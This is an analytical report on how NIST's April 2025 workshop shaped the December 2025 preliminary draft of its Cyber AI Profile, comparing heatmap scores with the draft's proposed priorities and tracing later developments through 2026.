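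It is unclear from the heatmaps whether data should get special treatment. Data Security's April score of 1.0, the highest that month, seems to support it. In the heatmap for the August session on securing AI, Data Security scored only 0.37 and supply chain risk rose from 0.5 to 1.0, although NIST listed the same example sources both times. NIST did not explain the change on the slides.

The case for a fourth area depends on which problem people want to solve. Data theft and tampering are ordinary cybersecurity concerns that fit within the existing areas. Whether an organization may use the data at all is mainly a legal and privacy question. A fourth area would handle that question poorly, because NIST would still have to build the area out of cybersecurity outcomes. The Data Governance and Management Profile, which NIST is developing from the CSF, the Privacy Framework and the AI RMF together,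 is a better place for it, and NIST linked to that project directly below the participants' request. However, a small company would have to find and read a second document to learn whether it should feed its customers' records to a model.

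## What the December 2025 draft took from the workshop

After the April workshop and the July blog post, NIST held three online working sessions in August and September 2025, one for each Focus Area. According to Megas and colleagues, the sessions were meant to identify the cybersecurity priorities NIST needed for the profile. NIST's *Summer 2025 Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* page lists the blog post next to the session materials, so NIST presumably saw the April results as background for the sessions.

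NIST published the preliminary draft on December 16. In the press release, *Draft NIST Guidelines Rethink Cybersecurity for the AI Era*, NIST described it as the result of a yearlong effort and said that more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest. That is over 40 times the number of in-person places at the workshop, though many members may only have read the emails. IR 8578 was still unpublished, so Megas and colleagues cite the blog post when they refer to the workshop.

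### The tables and the Proposed Priorities

Most of the draft is six tables, one for each CSF Function, which together fill more than 70 pages. They follow the format NIST showed in August, with a row for each Subcategory and a column for each Focus Area. Another column gives general considerations about AI.

The row on preventing unauthorized software (PR.PS-05) shows how the columns differ. Under Secure, the concern is that AI agents can sometimes run arbitrary code, and the advice is to restrict, isolate or forbid this in most cases. Under Defend, the concern is that someone might add an unapproved model or script to the organization's security tools. Under Thwart, it is that unscanned software can carry malware into the organization.

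The row also has a Proposed Priority in each Focus Area column. A 1 (high) marks the outcomes organizations should typically address first, and a 2 (moderate) marks the next ones. A 3 is "foundational," but Megas and colleagues stress that this does not mean low priority. They call the rating "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field, expert judgment or both, and expect organizations to change the ratings to suit their circumstances.

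| Function | Subcategories | 1s under Secure | 1s under Defend | 1s under Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |

Within one Focus Area, the ratings narrow the list a good deal. They help less if an organization cares about all three Focus Areas, because 48 of the 106 Subcategories are rated 1 in at least one. Only six are rated 1 in all three. Three of those cover identifying vulnerabilities, threats and their likely impact, and the others cover general staff training, keeping logs and finding the root cause of an incident.

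A high priority doesn't mean that AI changes what an organization has to do. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply," and some of those entries still have a high priority (1). One example under Secure is monitoring suppliers' risks (GV.SC-07), where the methods stay largely the same but the work is extremely important.

The phrase's frequency is also a rough test of NIST's premise that AI does not necessarily require a fundamentally new approach. The phrase appears in about 70% of the Thwart entries, just over half of the Secure entries and about a fifth of the Defend entries. This fits the workshop, where participants proposed more new measures for Secure than for Thwart. It is only weak evidence for the premise, since the people who applied the phrase were already working from that premise.

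### Where the draft cites the workshop

Four rows list the blog post as an Informative Reference. Megas and colleagues write that these references informed the considerations and priorities, so a citation is fairly good evidence that the workshop affected the text. All four are in the Govern table, in the column of general considerations, and their wording is close to the blog post's:

- GV.OC-02, on stakeholders' needs, notes that AI raises questions for legal, technical, procurement and governance teams, the same four groups that participants named.
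- GV.RM-03 tells organizations to integrate AI risk into their existing enterprise risk management and governance.
- GV.SC-01 covers the origins of AI components, including data, code libraries and hardware, and the vulnerabilities they may bring.
- GV.SC-02 recommends an AI SBOM, the inventory of an AI system's components, for transparency and accountability.

None of these rows has a 1, and GV.RM-03 and GV.SC-02 have only 3s. For GV.SC-02, all three Focus Area columns contain only the standard-practices phrase. An organization that followed the draft's suggestion to address the 1s first would not reach the AI SBOM until much later. NIST therefore accepted the workshop's clearest contributions but did not treat them as urgent.

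The introduction also links to the blog post, but the draft's list of 52 references omits it. The other five tables don't cite the post.

### Probable traces

Other passages match requests from the workshop without citing it. Participants wanted organizations to manage the "non-human identities" of AI agents. PR.AA-01 recommends giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials, and PR.AA-05 recommends granting agents only the permissions their role requires. Both have a priority of 1 under Secure.

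Participants also wanted plans for returning to the last known-good version of a model. PR.DS-11, which has a priority of 2 under Secure, calls for protected and tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files, so that an organization can recover quickly from poisoning. Megas and colleagues note in PR.IR-03 that restoring an older version won't solve the problem if it has the same weakness, and that building a model without the weakness may be difficult.

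The request for measurable benchmarks has a counterpart in ID.IM-01, on learning from evaluations. Megas and colleagues warn there that accuracy often gives an incomplete picture of a model's performance, and recommend choosing metrics that fit the organization's goals. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that it catches. A common single score, F1, combines the two:

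F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score doesn't distinguish a tool with 90% precision and 50% recall from one with 50% precision and 90% recall, because both score about 0.64. The first misses half of all attacks, while half of the second's alerts are false. A company whose analysts are already overwhelmed might prefer the first, and a company that can't risk missing an intrusion would want the second.

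Megas and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in the Defend column for GV.SC-01, where an intruder triggers a detector so often that the detector learns to treat the behavior as a false alarm. They suggest not letting the detector learn while in use, or checking the data it learns from.

These matches do not prove that the ideas came from the workshop. NIST also drew on written comments, the working sessions, experts and a continuing literature review. Commenters had written about AI agents before the April workshop. Four of the five organizations whose documents NIST mapped for the April heatmap (Databricks, OWASP, MITRE and the European Union's cybersecurity agency) are also cited throughout the tables. Advice on securing agents or backing up data could easily have come from any of these sources.

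Bronwyn Patrick and Julie Snyder worked on the blog post and are also among the draft's nine authors, so similar wording may reflect their own habits. But they could also have carried ideas from the breakout rooms into the draft without citing anything, so the four citations probably understate the workshop's influence.

The workshop probably also influenced the draft's format, though at most by encouraging NIST to keep elements it had thought of beforehand. The draft includes the priorities, explanations and references that NIST had asked about in Track B.

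### The heatmap and the priorities

The April heatmap scored whole Categories by how much existing AI security guidance emphasized them. Its sources seem to have been mainly about protecting AI systems, so the fairest comparison is with the ratings under Secure.

| Category | Heatmap score | Ratings of its Subcategories under Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security | 1.0 | 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Asset Management | 0.7 | 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
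| Adverse Event Analysis | 0.5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Awareness and Training | 0.3 | 1, 2 |
| Incident Analysis | 0.0 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Recovery Plan Execution | 0.0 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 |

The draft's ratings loosely match the workshop's heatmap scores. Asset Management and Data Security scored highest on the heatmap, and their average ratings in the draft are still among the best of any Category. Within Data Security, stored data and data in use have the top rating of 1, backups have a 2, and data in transit has only a 3. The lower rating for data in transit is plausible, since encrypting a connection works the same way whether or not the data will train a model.

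Awareness and Training moved up the most clearly. It scored only 0.3 in April, but in the December draft, general staff training (PR.AT-01) has a 1 in all three columns. Under Secure, staff need to know a model's limitations. Under Defend, analysts have to recognize invented or manipulated output before acting on it, and under Thwart, employees have to keep up with AI-generated phishing. The Category may have scored so low on the heatmap because guidance on protecting AI systems rarely needs to cover phishing.

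No Category under Respond had scored above 0.1, yet finding the root cause of an incident (RS.AN-03) has a 1 in every column. Megas and colleagues write that organizations may need new expertise and tools to diagnose attacks on AI, and should look for signs that an attacker used AI. Keeping incident data (RS.AN-07) has a 1 under Secure because investigators need to know which version of a dataset the model was trained on. These ratings, like the participants' request for new response plans, suggest that the published guidance had neglected incident response.

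Recovery did not rise in the same way. Its only priority of 1 is for RC.RP-02 under Defend, where AI helps decide which systems to restore first. Participants had asked instead how to recover an AI system that had been attacked. The draft addresses this in RC.RP-01, which covers cases from restoring a backup to completely retraining the model, and in ID.IM-04, which lists steps such as cutting a model's access to data and tools. Under Secure, however, RC.RP-01 has a priority of 2 and ID.IM-04 has a priority of 3.

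For 18 of the 21 Subcategories in Respond and Recover, the Thwart column also lists AI-specific references as "pending additional inputs." NIST may have rated some of these Subcategories lower partly because it had found little to recommend.

The draft does not explain how the ratings relate to the heatmap. The ratings also do not follow the scores in the August heatmap for securing AI. Supply chain risk had the top score of 1.0, but only two of that Category's ten Subcategories are rated 1 under Secure. NIST was right not to convert scores directly into ratings, because how much others have written about a Category does not determine how urgent its outcomes are. But without a reason for each change, readers cannot tell which changes came from the April discussion.

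### What NIST left out or postponed

The draft has no fourth Focus Area for sensitive data. It covers data mostly under Secure, as commenters had asked in writing. GV.SC-01 recommends giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. ID.AM-07, on data inventories, has a priority of 1 and refers readers to the Privacy Framework. Considerations beyond cybersecurity are out of scope. An organization can add a Focus Area but would have to write the content itself.

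Participants had also asked for a common vocabulary. Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI, so that the profile would stay useful as the field changes, and they left the glossary empty, promising to fill it in later. Their examples of AI systems include language models and agents but also search engines and scheduling software. With a scope this broad, a company can't avoid the guidance by arguing that its system isn't AI, but two companies may not count the same systems as AI.

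The December draft leaves most references to the AI RMF for a later version because NIST was revising that framework under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. However, both training Subcategories cite an item from the AI RMF's companion document on generative AI. The delay left one of the workshop's main questions only partly answered. At a conference after the workshop, Megas had said the profile would explain how it relates to other frameworks, MeriTalk reported. According to the December press release, the finished version will include mappings to the AI RMF.

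The draft refers to MITRE's ATLAS throughout but never mentions the GDPR or ISO/IEC 27090, though participants wanted all three mapped. It also omits two security measures they suggested, a certification system and cryptographic signing of model files, although it recommends cryptographic signing for agents' identities.

NIST left most of the implementation detail to its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The draft lists SP 800-53 controls beside each Subcategory, but NIST copied them from its general mapping of Subcategories to controls, so they are the same ones it would list for an organization without AI. For PR.AA-05, for example, the list includes AC-06, the control on least privilege. An overlay for agents could specify how to apply that control to a program that chooses its own tools. NIST planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups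 of agents. An organization that wants detailed instructions will therefore need both the profile and an overlay.

### The profile since January 2026

NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026, and discussed it at the second workshop on January 14. According to the abstract of IR 8607, by Megas and colleagues, participants discussed the need for consistent AI terms, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, opportunities for AI-enabled defense, and resources such as use cases that would make the profile easier to apply. NIST also gave an update on COSAiS at the workshop.

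Three more online sessions followed in the spring, each open to up to 500 people. NIST (2026) announced them in an email as a follow-up to the January workshop and the comments. The first, on April 28, covered the profile's content, including how to clarify the priorities and considerations. The second, on May 5, covered how to strengthen the material on agentic AI and zero trust. Participants had called zero-trust principles essential in April 2025, but the preliminary draft mentioned them only briefly. The third, on May 12, covered other formats for the draft, which NIST had published as static tables.

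The September 2026 order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" has since made the vocabulary harder to settle. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still use "AI." AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so the term fits the draft's search engines and scheduling software poorly. The draft keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, though NIST has renamed the project page.

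NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In November, NIST still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments," and the preliminary draft was the only version of the profile on the page.
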